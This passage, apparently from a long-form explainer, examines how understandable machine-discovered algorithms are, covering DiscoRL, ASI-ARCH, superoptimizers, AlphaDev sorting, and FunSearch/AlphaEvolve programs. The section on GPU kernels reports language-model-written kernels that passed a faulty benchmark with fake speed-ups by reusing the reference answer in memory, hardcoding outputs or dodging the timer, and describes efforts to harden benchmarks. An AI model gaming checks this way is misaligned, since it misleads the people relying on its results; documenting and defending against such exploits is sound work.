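DQN is a standard method for reinforcement learning, the kind of training that AlphaChip uses. The learning system, or agent, estimates the future reward from each action and corrects those estimates with a fixed formula. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL replaces that formula with a neural network (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*).

This network takes the agent's predictions and rewards as input and produces targets for the agent's actions and predictions. Training then moves the agent's outputs towards these targets. The agent also makes extra predictions with no predefined meaning, so the search can find uses for them.

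To discover the rule, Oh and colleagues used one rule network to train many agents at once in different games. They repeatedly adjusted that network in the direction that would improve the agents' performance. The Disco103 version came from 103 games, and its discovery used 2,048 chip cores for 60 hours, according to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*. It matched or outperformed many human-designed rules and also worked in games that weren't used to discover it.

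Oh and colleagues found that the extra predictions contain information about the near future, such as large rewards and how undecided the agent will be. The finding helps explain the rule, but it is far less explicit than a formula that someone can work through by hand. There are also two sets of weights to understand, the rule's and those of the agent it trains.

People mostly have to test Disco103 to learn how it behaves in new conditions. Gaspard used it to train five small agents on each of six tasks and compared them with agents trained by DQN. Disco103 did better on two Atari games, Qbert and Seaquest, and worse on the other four tasks. In Breakout it averaged 1.55 points, while DQN averaged 9.18 and an untrained rule network 1.42. The Breakout result is surprising because that game is one of the Atari games used to develop Disco103. However, Gaspard's agents were much smaller than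 DeepMind's, and they read the game's memory instead of its screen. Nobody can tell from the rule's weights which of these differences mattered.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used more than 1,800 runs to study Disco103 in cooperative tasks, where the agent's partner is also learning. In short runs of a navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the original, untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than before training, so the partner's learning had hidden the agent's decline. In a cooking game, agents trained with a standard method scored 18.49 with their usual partners but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103's agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners.

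### Turning a learned rule into a formula

Researchers can sometimes extract a readable rule from a neural network. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* starts with LPO, a learned function that penalises an agent for changing its behaviour too much in one update. The researchers analysed what the network had learned and used it to write a new rule as an explicit formula.

LPO was a good candidate for this because all of its inputs come from two quantities: how much more or less likely the update makes an action, and how much better than expected that action turned out. People can therefore plot the function as a surface and look at its shape.

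In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Alexander Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an automated search for a formula that imitates the learned network. Formulas worked poorly for rules with many inputs or a memory carried from step to step. DiscoRL has such a memory, so it would probably be hard to convert into a formula.

Goldie and colleagues also had a language model write new rules as code. The model could find effective rules within tens of attempts, as long as it started from a good existing rule. By comparison, the Lion search had to evaluate 20,000 to 30,000 programs per run.

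### Architectures written by language-model agents

Language models can also write the code for whole architectures, so people no longer need to list the allowed operations in advance. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system of language-model agents that propose architectures, train them, analyse the results and try again.

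The system worked on *linear attention*. Most language models compare each word of a text with every earlier word, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each word, which takes much less computation for long texts. The system started from DeltaNet, an existing linear attention design.

Each candidate's score gave equal weight to its training error, its results on standard tests, and a language model's rating of its complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. None of the earlier searches rewarded anything so close to legibility, although a language model's rating of elegance is still a proxy for it.

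ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments on small networks. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 of the better designs at a larger size, and 105 of them beat the existing ones. They then trained five at 1.3 billion weights. (*ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same number of rounds and the same number of successful architectures, so it appears to describe the same run and doesn't independently confirm it.)

The researchers could check the designs for one flaw without understanding them. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so an architecture that leaks information from later words will score misleadingly well. To detect this, they altered later words and checked that the network's calculations for earlier words stayed the same. They also discarded any small network whose training error was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, as a probable leak.

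### What people can explain about these designs

Xu and colleagues could describe all five architectures in ordinary technical terms. Each sends data along several paths, for example one for nearby words and one for distant words, and uses *gates*, learned controls that set how much each path contributes. In some designs, raising one path's contribution lowers another's. The best design, FusionGatedFIRNet, gives each path its own gate so that several can be fully open at once.

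These designs may be legible because they are fairly conventional. Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify where the ideas came from. Among the 105 successful architectures, it attributed 48.6% of the ideas to published research, 44.8% to the system's earlier experiments and 6.6% to original thinking. Successful designs also used familiar parts such as gates and convolutions more than the other designs did, and rarely used exotic ones.

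A clear description of an architecture doesn't show that its features cause its success. One way to test an explanation is to see whether it leads to improvements elsewhere. ASI-ARCH summarized its best designs as general rules and applied them to three other kinds of network. The average score rose by 2.05 points for one of them, but only by 0.35 and 0.14 for the others. These figures are for one selected variant of each kind, so they may slightly overstate the gains.

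The original improvement was small too. FusionGatedFIRNet averaged 52.01% across 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.11% for the weakest of the five. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, warns that noise often dominates comparisons between architectures at about this scale, even when models train on 100 billion words or word fragments, far more than the 15 billion Xu and colleagues used.

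In the paper's own results, a single test can account for most of a difference in average score. Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed successor to DeltaNet, averaged 0.58 points below it, and 0.47 of that came from one test of yes-or-no questions. The five new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. Someone could understand exactly how FusionGatedFIRNet works and still reasonably doubt whether it is a better design.

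A smaller search, described in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), produced a more specific explanation. It evaluated 63 candidates, and the winner was a design called Context-First DeltaNet. The existing design that it modifies stores its summary of the text in a grid of numbers. The new one adds a single list of numbers that contributes the same background information to every lookup. It updates the list first, then adjusts the grid to correct the remaining error. This resembles the common statistical approach of estimating an average first and then modeling the deviations from it. The design still beat the alternatives at 1.3 billion weights.

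Different agents can also produce quite different designs for the same task. *AutoBCI* (2026) compares six searches for networks that interpret brain signals, each using a different language model. Gemini's best design combined banks of filters with a form of attention, while DeepSeek's used filters of several sizes and measured how the signals vary together. The two designs scored 63.59% and 63.10%, respectively. An engineer can follow how either design works, but probably won't find a reason the task required it.

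### Separating the changes that matter

Many people now run a simpler kind of search called autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. An agent edits one file of training code, trains a small language model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts new text. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) describes a version in which the agent makes one coherent change at a time and reverses it if the score doesn't improve. After about 100 experiments, people have a finished program and a list of the changes that helped.

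That list makes the program easier to understand, but it can mislead people about why the program is better. An agent that redesigns a network may also adjust its learning rate, and that change could explain the whole improvement. The molecular study therefore includes a second agent with the same instructions, except that it is not allowed to change the architecture. If both agents do equally well, the new architecture probably wasn't responsible for the gain.

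The five-minute limit also affects what the agent finds. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) points out that a change can help by making the model learn more from each piece of text or by letting it process more text in the time available. An architecture that wins a five-minute run because it is fast might not win after a month of training. Shu and colleagues found a similar problem in 2019, when searches that cut training short selected cells that learned quickly but were not reliably more accurate.

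## Short machine-code programs found by search

People had to shorten the program behind Lion before they could explain it, but other searches look for short programs from the start. These searches produce machine code, the simple instructions a processor carries out directly, and many of the programs they find have fewer than 20 instructions. The programs can look baffling, but people can often decode them in minutes. For some, passing a handful of tests proves that they work on every input.

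### A sign function in four instructions

Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a program that finds the shortest machine code for a small task. A person supplies code that already works. The superoptimizer then tries every sequence of one instruction from a chosen set, every sequence of two, and so on, until one does the same job. Because it tries shorter sequences first, the first match is the shortest that the set allows.

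Massalin's main example is the sign function, which gives 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. A standard compiler, which translates source code into machine code, needed nine instructions for it on the Motorola 68020 processor. Massalin estimated that most programmers would need eight, and clever ones six. These programmers would compare the number with zero and use *branches*, instructions that jump to another part of the program depending on the result. The superoptimizer found a version with four instructions and no branches.

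The program uses two registers, d0 and d1, which are storage slots in the processor. The input x starts in d0, and the answer ends up in d1. The program also uses the carry, a single bit that becomes 1 when an addition overflows the register or a subtraction borrows. A 32-bit register stores −5 as 2³² − 5, so doubling a number overflows exactly when the number is negative.

| Instruction | What it calculates | x = 5 | x = −5 | x = 0 |
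|---|---|---|---|---|
| `add.l d0,d0` | d0 + d0, into d0 | d0 = 10, carry 0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 |
| `subx.l d1,d1` | d1 − d1 − carry, into d1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| `negx.l d0` | 0 − d0 − carry, into d0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 |
| `addx.l d1,d1` | d1 + d1 + carry, into d1 | d1 = 1 | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 |

The first instruction puts the sign of x into the carry. The second subtracts d1 from itself, so d1's old contents don't matter, and leaves −1 in d1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise. The third produces a number that the program never uses, but it also sets the carry to 1 unless x was zero. The last instruction combines d1 with the carry.

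Massalin called the logic of the sign function code "really convoluted". The code is hard to recognize at a glance because it contains no comparison and neither of the numbers 1 and −1, but tracing three inputs is enough to make clear what it does.

Decoding one of these programs also makes the next one easier to decode. The first two instructions of the sign function appear again in the superoptimizer's program for absolute values. On the Intel 8086, the sign function takes only three instructions because a single instruction replaces those two. Massalin considered this better understanding of how instructions combine one of the most interesting results.

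Another program converts a two-digit decimal number, stored with four bits for each digit, into ordinary binary. The stored form of 47, read as binary, is 4 × 16 + 7 = 71. The program isolates the 64, divides it by 8 and subtracts the result from 71 three times, which gives 71 − 24 = 47. This works because the stored form counts each ten as 16, which is 6 too many, and three eighths of 16 is 6.

### From test runs to proofs

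Massalin's first version proved that a candidate matched the original by turning both into logical expressions, but it could check only about 40 programs per second. Massalin switched to running each candidate on chosen inputs, which allowed 50,000 checks per second. For the sign function, these inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every number from −1024 to 1024. Massalin read the programs that passed and never found a wrong one. The developer of the GNU superoptimizer, a free program of the same kind, hadn't found one either, but still told users to check every sequence before using it.

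That advice is sensible, because the riskiest input for the sign function lies far outside Massalin's tests. Doubling −2,147,483,648, the most negative number that fits in the register, leaves exactly 0 in d0. If the third instruction used only d0, it would treat this input like zero, and the answer would be −2. But it also subtracts the carry, which is 1, so it still borrows and the answer is correctly −1. A careful reader can work this out, but today it would be easier to run the program on all 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, which takes a modern processor seconds. At 50,000 runs per second, it would have taken about a day.

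Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as programs get longer. Massalin's search took several hours to reach programs of 12 instructions. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, which instead makes random changes to a program. Its cost function counts the wrong bits in the program's output on 32 test inputs and adds an estimate of the running time. If a program passes every test, STOKE translates it and the original into logical formulas, and a theorem prover checks whether any starting state would make their outputs differ. If none would, the programs are equivalent. Otherwise, STOKE adds the state the prover found to the tests. Proofs are too slow to use on every candidate, because STOKE can complete fewer than 100 per second, compared with almost 500,000 test runs.

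STOKE shortened a multiplication routine from a cryptography library to 11 instructions and made it 1.6 times as fast as the compiler's version. One of those instructions copies a register to itself, which on this processor also clears the upper half of the register. The routine fails without this instruction, but a reader could easily overlook its effect and think it pointless, as with the unconnected cells in Thompson's circuit.

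Search can also make code clearer. In another test, Schkufza and colleagues gave STOKE a function that turns a into b, b into c and c into a. Its human author had used an obscure series of bit operations to avoid slow branches, and the compilers translated them literally. STOKE replaced them with five instructions that perform the mapping directly, using the processor's instruction for copying a value only if a condition holds.

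### Sorting as a game

Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, applied the methods of Google DeepMind's chess and Go programs to machine code. They looked for programs that sort three, four or five numbers. Software that sorts long lists calls such routines repeatedly, so small savings add up.

The AlphaDev system treats programming as a single-player game in which each move adds one instruction to the program. The player sees the program so far and its effects on the registers and memory for a set of test inputs. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates their outcomes, and a search uses these to look ahead. The reward depends on how correctly the program sorts the test inputs and how fast it runs. For programs without branches, AlphaDev uses length as a proxy for speed.

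The best human programs were based on *sorting networks*, fixed series of steps that each compare two values and swap them if they are out of order. AlphaDev reduced the instruction count from 18 to 17 for sorting three numbers and from 46 to 42 for five. For four numbers, it matched the human count of 28.

### The missing instruction

A compare-and-swap step normally takes four instructions, as Ullrich and Hack (2024) explain in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*. One copies a value to a spare register so that the swap doesn't destroy it, one compares, and two move values depending on the result. Three steps take 12 instructions. Loading three numbers from memory and storing them again takes six more, for a total of 18.

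AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers, A, B and C, leaves out the copy in the last step. The first step puts B and C in order, so that B ≤ C. The second compares A with C and puts the larger last. A standard third step would compare B with the smaller of A and C, and put the minimum of all three numbers first. AlphaDev's program instead compares B with A itself and puts the smaller first. The result is the same because C cannot be less than B, and no copy is needed because A is still in its own register.

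If the numbers are 7, 9 and 4, the first step makes B = 4 and C = 9. The smaller of 7 and 4 is 4, which is also the smallest of all three. Without the first step, B would still be 9, and the program would wrongly put 7 first.

The last step therefore works only because of the first, and someone who reused it elsewhere as an ordinary compare-and-swap could get wrong answers. The search saved an instruction by making the steps slightly less independent, and that independence is what makes sorting networks easy to follow. According to Ullrich and Hack, an ordinary compiler would not find this saving because it requires reasoning about what the minimum and maximum operations mean.

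### Thirteen tests for every input

Three 32-bit numbers can take 2⁹⁶ combinations of values, about 8 × 10²⁸, far too many to test. But AlphaDev's program only compares values and moves them, so it does exactly the same thing to 1, 2, 3 as to 10, 500, 7000. Testing one example of each possible ordering is therefore enough.

Three numbers can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties. In six of these, all three numbers differ. In another six, exactly two are equal, because there are three ways to choose the equal pair and the third number can be larger or smaller. In the last, all three are equal. Five numbers have 541 orderings, still few enough to check almost instantly.

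A program that passes all 13 tests sorts any three numbers, provided it only compares and moves values. Anyone can check that condition by glancing through the 17 instructions, and can then rely on the program without knowing why the missing copy is safe. The program's shortness is more useful to people who want to explain the trick or apply it elsewhere.

The tests need to include ties. Ullrich and Hack used only the six orderings without ties and argued that these were enough, but for some programs they aren't. One variant of AlphaDev's program finds the smaller of A and C, then moves B into first place only if that value is greater than B. It is just as short, and it sorts all six orderings without ties. But if A is 9 and both B and C are 4, the smaller of A and C equals B, so the program leaves the 9 in first place and outputs 9, 4, 9.

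Another shortcut, testing a program only on sequences of 0s and 1s, fails in a similar way. A sorting network that sorts every such sequence will sort any numbers, but Mankowitz and colleagues showed that this is not true of machine code in general, where comparing and moving are separate instructions. Their 26-instruction counterexample sorts all 16 sequences of four 0s and 1s but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. They then proved that the shortcut works if the program obeys certain restrictions on when it may move values. These restrictions let them check programs for eight numbers with 256 tests instead of 545,835, but might have excluded some shorter programs.

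### How new and useful the sorting programs were

AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five numbers became part of libc++, a widely used C++ standard library. Mankowitz and colleagues first translated them from machine code into C++, so people had to work out what the code did before submitting it for review. For five numbers, they used a 43-instruction program instead of the shortest one because it translated into more efficient C++.

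On one Intel processor, the new code cut the time for sorting five whole numbers by about 71%, but for 262,144 numbers it cut the time by only about 1%. With decimal numbers, that processor sorted the long list about 1% more slowly than before. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance* (Aly, Jensen and ElAarag, 2025) reports better results for its own version of quicksort, a common sorting method. With AlphaDev's routines, that version was 1.5 times as fast as classical quicksort on lists of 10,000 numbers that were already in order.

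Most of the gain on short lists probably came from avoiding branches, since the old library code used them. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe et al., 2015) had already reported that branch-free code for short lists made quicksort significantly faster. The instruction AlphaDev removed was a copy between registers, which takes a modern processor very little time.

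Mankowitz and colleagues also wrote that a brute-force search had proved that no program for sorting three numbers has fewer than 17 instructions. Neri (2023) gave two counterexamples in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, one with 14 instructions and a loop, the other with 15 and no branches. The second uses a small lookup table and subtracts a register from itself with the carry, the same trick as in Massalin's sign function. The claim does seem to hold if programs are limited to the instructions AlphaDev could use, because Ullrich and Hack found the same minimum in a separate search.

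Neri also wrote a straightforward C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's program. AlphaDev's program took 6% to 29% longer to run in Neri's tests. Length and running time were almost perfectly correlated among the branch-free programs that Mankowitz and colleagues had generated themselves, but length did not reliably predict the speed of programs written in another way. For routines with branches that sort up to five numbers, the correlation was −0.68, meaning longer programs tended to be faster, so AlphaDev had to use measured running times.

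Finding these programs doesn't require a neural network either. Ullrich and Hack's search found a shortest program for three numbers in 97 milliseconds on a notebook computer, while AlphaDev took about six minutes on specialized hardware. They also listed all 5,602 of the shortest programs that passed their six tests. These programs used only 23 different combinations of instructions, so most differed only in instruction order or choice of registers. Many of these details are probably arbitrary, as with the architectures in the previous section.

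### GPU kernels and faulty tests

Graphics processing units (GPUs) carry out many calculations at once, and most AI models run on them. A GPU *kernel* is a program for one operation, such as multiplying two large grids of numbers. Language models now write many kernels, but people cannot check them as thoroughly as a program that sorts three numbers. A kernel does arithmetic on its input values, so testing each ordering of them isn't enough. Testing every possible input is impractical, because a single 1,000 by 1,000 grid of 32-bit numbers has 2^32,000,000 possible contents. Evaluators usually compare a kernel's output on some random inputs with that of a slower reference program.

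In early 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language models that writes and improves kernels, and claimed very large speed-ups. The company had published the kernels, so outsiders could run them and found that some of the speed-ups were not real. The evaluation code, based on the public benchmark KernelBench, had accepted kernels that didn't perform the required computation.

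*Kevin* (2025) describes one of the flaws in KernelBench. The evaluation ran the reference program first, and the kernel could then receive the same memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that calculated only part of the result could therefore pass, and would look fast. The solution was to run the kernel before the reference program. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) links this kind of flaw to one of Sakana's matrix multiplication kernels.

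Additional random inputs would not have exposed this flaw, because the correct answer would already have been in memory each time. A trusted checker also has to be separate from the artifact it checks. Someone who read the kernel might have noticed that it did not compute part of the output, so reading the code can catch errors that the tests miss.

Sakana's researchers responded with a stricter benchmark, described in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It tests kernels in more varied conditions and uses language models to help identify incorrect ones. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), the researchers also demonstrated kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Some contained fixed answers for particular inputs, and others relied on assumptions about a network's weights.

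By 2026, benchmark designers expected such behaviour and tried to prevent it in advance:

- *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* collects 15 known ways to exploit KernelBench, such as disabling the timer or doing the work where the timer doesn't measure it. One AI agent looks for exploits and another repairs the evaluation code.
- *MusaCoder* (2026) treats cheating as a separate category of result, alongside failed compilation, crashes and wrong answers.
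- *CANN Bench* (2026) gives credit for speed only if the evaluator can validate the output and confirm that the submitted kernel accounts for the measured time.

*Kernel Contracts* argues that the Sakana case also required tests on input sizes that the search had not used. Even then, a kernel could fail on sizes that nobody tried.

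## Readable programs evolved with language models

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve produce programs that look much easier to follow than Massalin's machine code. The programs are usually in Python, with named variables and sometimes comments. Finding out why they work has taken from minutes to several days, and in some cases nobody has managed it.

### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

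FunSearch (2023) searches for a program that produces a good solution, instead of searching for the solution itself. It uses the usual search loop, with a language model in place of random mutation. Most random changes to a Python program would break it, whereas a language model usually writes code that runs. As Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues explain in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), each round runs many programs, discards those with invalid outputs and keeps the few with the best scores. The language model then receives some of these and writes similar ones. The search cannot change the scoring program.

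AlphaEvolve (2025) is FunSearch's successor. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that FunSearch evolves a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and uses millions of samples from the language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve a whole file of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples.

FunSearch's developers claimed that its programs "tend to be more interpretable than raw solutions". A raw solution might be a list of several hundred points, while a program shows how to generate them. Georgiev and colleagues add that many elegant mathematical objects can be described in short code, so searching among programs may favour orderly solutions over messy ones.

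*ResearchEVO* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that these systems produce code but don't explain it, so people still have to work out what it means.

### Packing items into bins

Herrmann and Pallez tested the claim on *online bin packing*, one of the problems on which FunSearch's developers had reported progress. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives. All bins have the same capacity, and the aim is to use as few as possible.

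A standard rule, BestFit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. FirstFit uses the first bin with room, and WorstFit uses the emptiest. FunSearch's programs similarly score every bin with enough room, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score.

FunSearch evolved the program c12 for bins with a capacity of 150 and items whose sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. The score depends only on how much space the bin would have left after taking the item:

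| Space left afterwards | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when three bins have 45, 55 and 70 units of space left. The item would leave 5, 15 or 30 units, depending on the bin, so c12 scores the bins 2, 0.97 and 0.99 and puts the item in the first. Without that bin, c12 would choose the one with 70 units left, while BestFit would choose the one with 55.

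The reason is that no item is smaller than 20, so 15 units left in a bin are wasted. A bin with 30 left can still take an item of up to 30, and the bin with 55 left stays available for a closer fit, such as an item of 52. So c12 fills up a bin if at most 7 units go to waste, and otherwise leaves space that later items can use.

This helps only if enough items are still to come. c12 used about 2% fewer bins than BestFit on sequences of 500 items, but did worse on average on sequences of fewer than 90 items.

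Lines 11 to 20 of the program are never useful. They set the scores for bins that would have 8 to 20 units of space left, but an empty bin is always available. No item is larger than 100, so an empty bin would have at least 50 units left and score 0.99, which is higher than any score those lines can assign. A reader might wonder why the score drops to 0.9 and then climbs again, but this doesn't affect which bin the program chooses.

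Herrmann and Pallez wrote a simpler version that uses BestFit if at most about 7 units would be left, and otherwise uses FirstFit among the bins that would have more than 21 left. It used the same number of bins as c12 on 68.8% of the test sequences, and the difference was always less than two bins.

### A threshold that is not in the code

The program c14 is shorter than c12 but much harder to understand. FunSearch evolved it for bins with a capacity of 100 and items whose sizes average about 40, with few small ones. For an item of size s and a bin with b left, it first calculates:

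f = (b − 100)² / s + b² / s² + b² / s³

It then makes this number negative unless the item would fill the bin exactly. Finally, it subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score.

Without the last step, c14 would be fairly easy to follow. The value of f nearly always falls as a bin gets emptier, so the program would fill a bin exactly if it could and otherwise open a new one. The subtraction changes this. Here is what happens to an item of size 40 if the list contains a bin with 45 left, then one with 80 left, then an empty one:

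| | 45 left | 80 left | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of f | 76.9 | 14.1 | 6.4 |
| After the change of sign | −76.9 | −14.1 | −6.4 |
| Final score | −76.9 | 62.8 | 7.7 |
| Final score if the first two bins swap places | −62.8 | −14.1 | 70.5 |

The item goes into the bin with 80 left. But if the first two bins were swapped, c14 would open a new bin, even though their order doesn't affect which choice is better.

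Herrmann and Pallez could not get any further by reading the code, so they ran c14 on 50,000 items and compared each of its choices with what WorstFit would have done. When neither rule opened a new bin, they usually chose the same existing bin. However, c14 often opened a new bin when an existing one still had room for the item, mostly when adding the item would have left less than about 20 units of space.

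That threshold of about 20 appears nowhere in the code. Herrmann and Pallez used it to summarize c14: fill a bin exactly if possible, otherwise use the emptiest old bin that would have more than 20 left, and if neither is possible, open a new one. The summary is only approximate, since in the example above it would choose the bin with 80 left in both cases.

They note that they would have needed the same experiments for a program whose code they couldn't see, and they describe only the experiments that worked. They conclude that c14 fails Kim and colleagues' test, since nobody could have predicted from its code that it would beat BestFit.

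Comments in the code don't necessarily help. EoH, a later system that evolves a plain-language description alongside each program, produced another program for the same item sizes. According to a comment in its code, one term penalizes large bins, but that term adds 0.5 to the score of any bin whose remaining space is more than four times the item's size.

### A rule with two adjustable numbers

Both FunSearch programs depend on the same idea, which Herrmann and Pallez turned into a general rule with two numbers, a and b:

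1. If the item would leave at most a units in some bin, use the bin with the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, consider only bins that would have at least b units left, and choose among them by FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit.
3. If there are no such bins, open a new one.

For c12's item sizes, the best version used FirstFit with a = 5 and b = 24. It beat BestFit by 2.71% on average and c12 by 0.71%. For c14's item sizes, the best version used WorstFit with a = 1 and b = 21, and beat BestFit by 3.39% but c14 by only 0.12%. All the experiments, including the search for good values of a and b, took a few minutes on a laptop.

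The evolved programs generalized poorly to other item sizes. For one distribution with larger items, c14's results were too poor to fit on the graph. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Herrmann and Pallez chose new values of a and b for each distribution, and their rule would also be specialized if those values were fixed. But people who understand the rule know what to adjust. They can also work out that, when there are few items, it could use up to c/(c − b) times the best possible number of bins, where c is the capacity. For a capacity of 150 and b = 24, that is about 19% more bins than necessary. Working out such a limit for c14 would be much harder.

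Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing in advance that something better than BestFit existed may have helped them. They also accept that their work follows the process FunSearch's developers had in mind, in which a program suggests a solution and researchers look for ideas in it. But they found no earlier research on bin packing with these particular item sizes, so beating BestFit does not mean that FunSearch outdid experts who had tried. The case suggests that evolved programs can provide useful clues, but not that they are easy to understand.

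### Selecting for simplicity

FunSearch scored c14 only on how well it packed bins, but researchers can also make simplicity part of the objective. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, which used AlphaEvolve to study how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors.

Their data included 129,087 moves by 411 people and 90,000 moves by each of four language models, all in 300-round games against simple computer opponents with exploitable habits. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that predict a player's next move from the game so far. It scored them on two things, the accuracy of their predictions and their *Halstead effort*, an estimate of how much work it takes to understand a piece of code. The usual formula is:

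effort = (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂) × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of different operators, such as + and ×, and n₂ is the number of different operands, such as variables and constants. N₁ and N₂ count every occurrence of operators and operands, respectively. The expression a × b + a × c has an effort of about 21.7, while the equivalent a × (b + c) has an effort of about 11.6 if brackets aren't counted as operators.

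Many programs predicted almost equally well but differed greatly in complexity. For each kind of player, Wang and colleagues therefore read the simplest program that scored within 0.005 of the best.

All of these programs estimated the value of the player's own moves and kept track of the opponent's. The program for people recorded only how often the opponent had played each move, as three numbers. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a three-by-three table that also accounted for the opponent's previous move. Gemini 2.5 Pro won more often than people did, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because it tracked the opponent in more detail. The program for GPT OSS 120B, the weakest of the four models, kept a three-number record like the one for people.

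Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses, because a program can predict a player's moves without working the way the player does. To test them, they refitted the program for people to data from the language models. It predicted worse than the programs evolved for those models, so the difference between people and the models is probably real. They also had a language model check other programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of those that predicted well also tracked the opponent, so this feature is less likely to be an accident of the program they chose to read. Nobody has yet checked whether the language models keep anything like these tables internally.

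A program with a low Halstead effort can still be hard to understand. Halstead effort depends only on counts of symbols, and c14 is only a few lines long. c14 is hard to understand because of how its last step interacts with a list of bins that keeps changing.

### A program that worked before anyone knew why

Requiring programs to solve a problem at many sizes can also make them clearer. Georgiev and colleagues call this AlphaEvolve's *generalizer mode*. They got more interpretable programs by showing AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small sizes. Ellenberg and colleagues, who were looking for large hypercubes among permutations, scored their programs across a wide range of sizes.

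A permutation is an ordering of n objects. Connecting orderings that differ by a swap of two objects produces networks, some of which contain a hypercube, which extends the square and the cube to more dimensions. For example, with four objects, choosing whether to swap the first two and whether to swap the last two gives four orderings, connected in a square. The mathematicians wanted to know how many dimensions such a hypercube can have.

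They scored each program on a closely related number, averaged over every n from 10 to 50. Their own best construction reached 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n. FunSearch, with a little manual adjustment, only matched this for odd n. AlphaEvolve then ran overnight, tried 3,000 to 5,000 programs for about $70, and found one whose score grew faster than any fixed multiple of n.

In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) recalls that he and his colleagues had a program that performed well, but they did not understand why. They spent several days "decompiling" it into something meaningful to humans.

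Most of the long program did little or nothing. It contained a simulated annealing routine that the researchers believe almost never ran, and a search through many possible constructions that always ended with the same one. They also noticed that the score for 2n was twice the score for n, plus n. By inspecting the small part of the code that determined the result, they found a simple description for the cases where n is a power of two.

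For n = 8, the ordering comes from writing each position from 0 to 7 as three binary digits and reversing the digits. Position 1, for example, is 001, which becomes 100, or 4. The full list is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. This ordering is one corner of the hypercube, and the same list backwards is the opposite corner.

This description let Ellenberg and colleagues prove that the construction works for every power of two. If n = 2ᵐ, the hypercube has m × 2ᵐ⁻¹ dimensions, and no hypercube can have more than twice as many. For n = 1,024 that is 5,120 dimensions, while their earlier formula gives 2,044.

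They could also describe all the other corners. Each ordering corresponds to an n by n grid with one mark in each row and column. The ordering is a corner of the hypercube if every way of dividing the grid into n equal rectangular blocks, with sides that are powers of two, puts exactly one mark in each block.

The mathematicians had already found the two opposite corners for n = 8 but had not noticed the binary pattern. They noticed it in the program because the program had to work for many sizes. The search also nearly failed to find it. Programs that reversed binary digits had appeared earlier in the run, but they did badly when n was not a power of two, and the final program did not descend from them as a result.

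Ellenberg and colleagues think it is probably no coincidence that this program was a big improvement, was easy to interpret and led to a proof. Small improvements on well-studied problems are often harder to explain. FunSearch had earlier found a record-sized *cap set* (a collection of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions. Ellenberg helped develop FunSearch, but he and his colleagues still have no satisfying explanation of why this set is so large, and they think there may not be one.

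### Studying the solution instead of the program

For many problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for a solution within a time limit, rather than one that writes down a solution. Georgiev and colleagues found these search programs hard to interpret, but once a program has found a solution, people can study that instead of the program.

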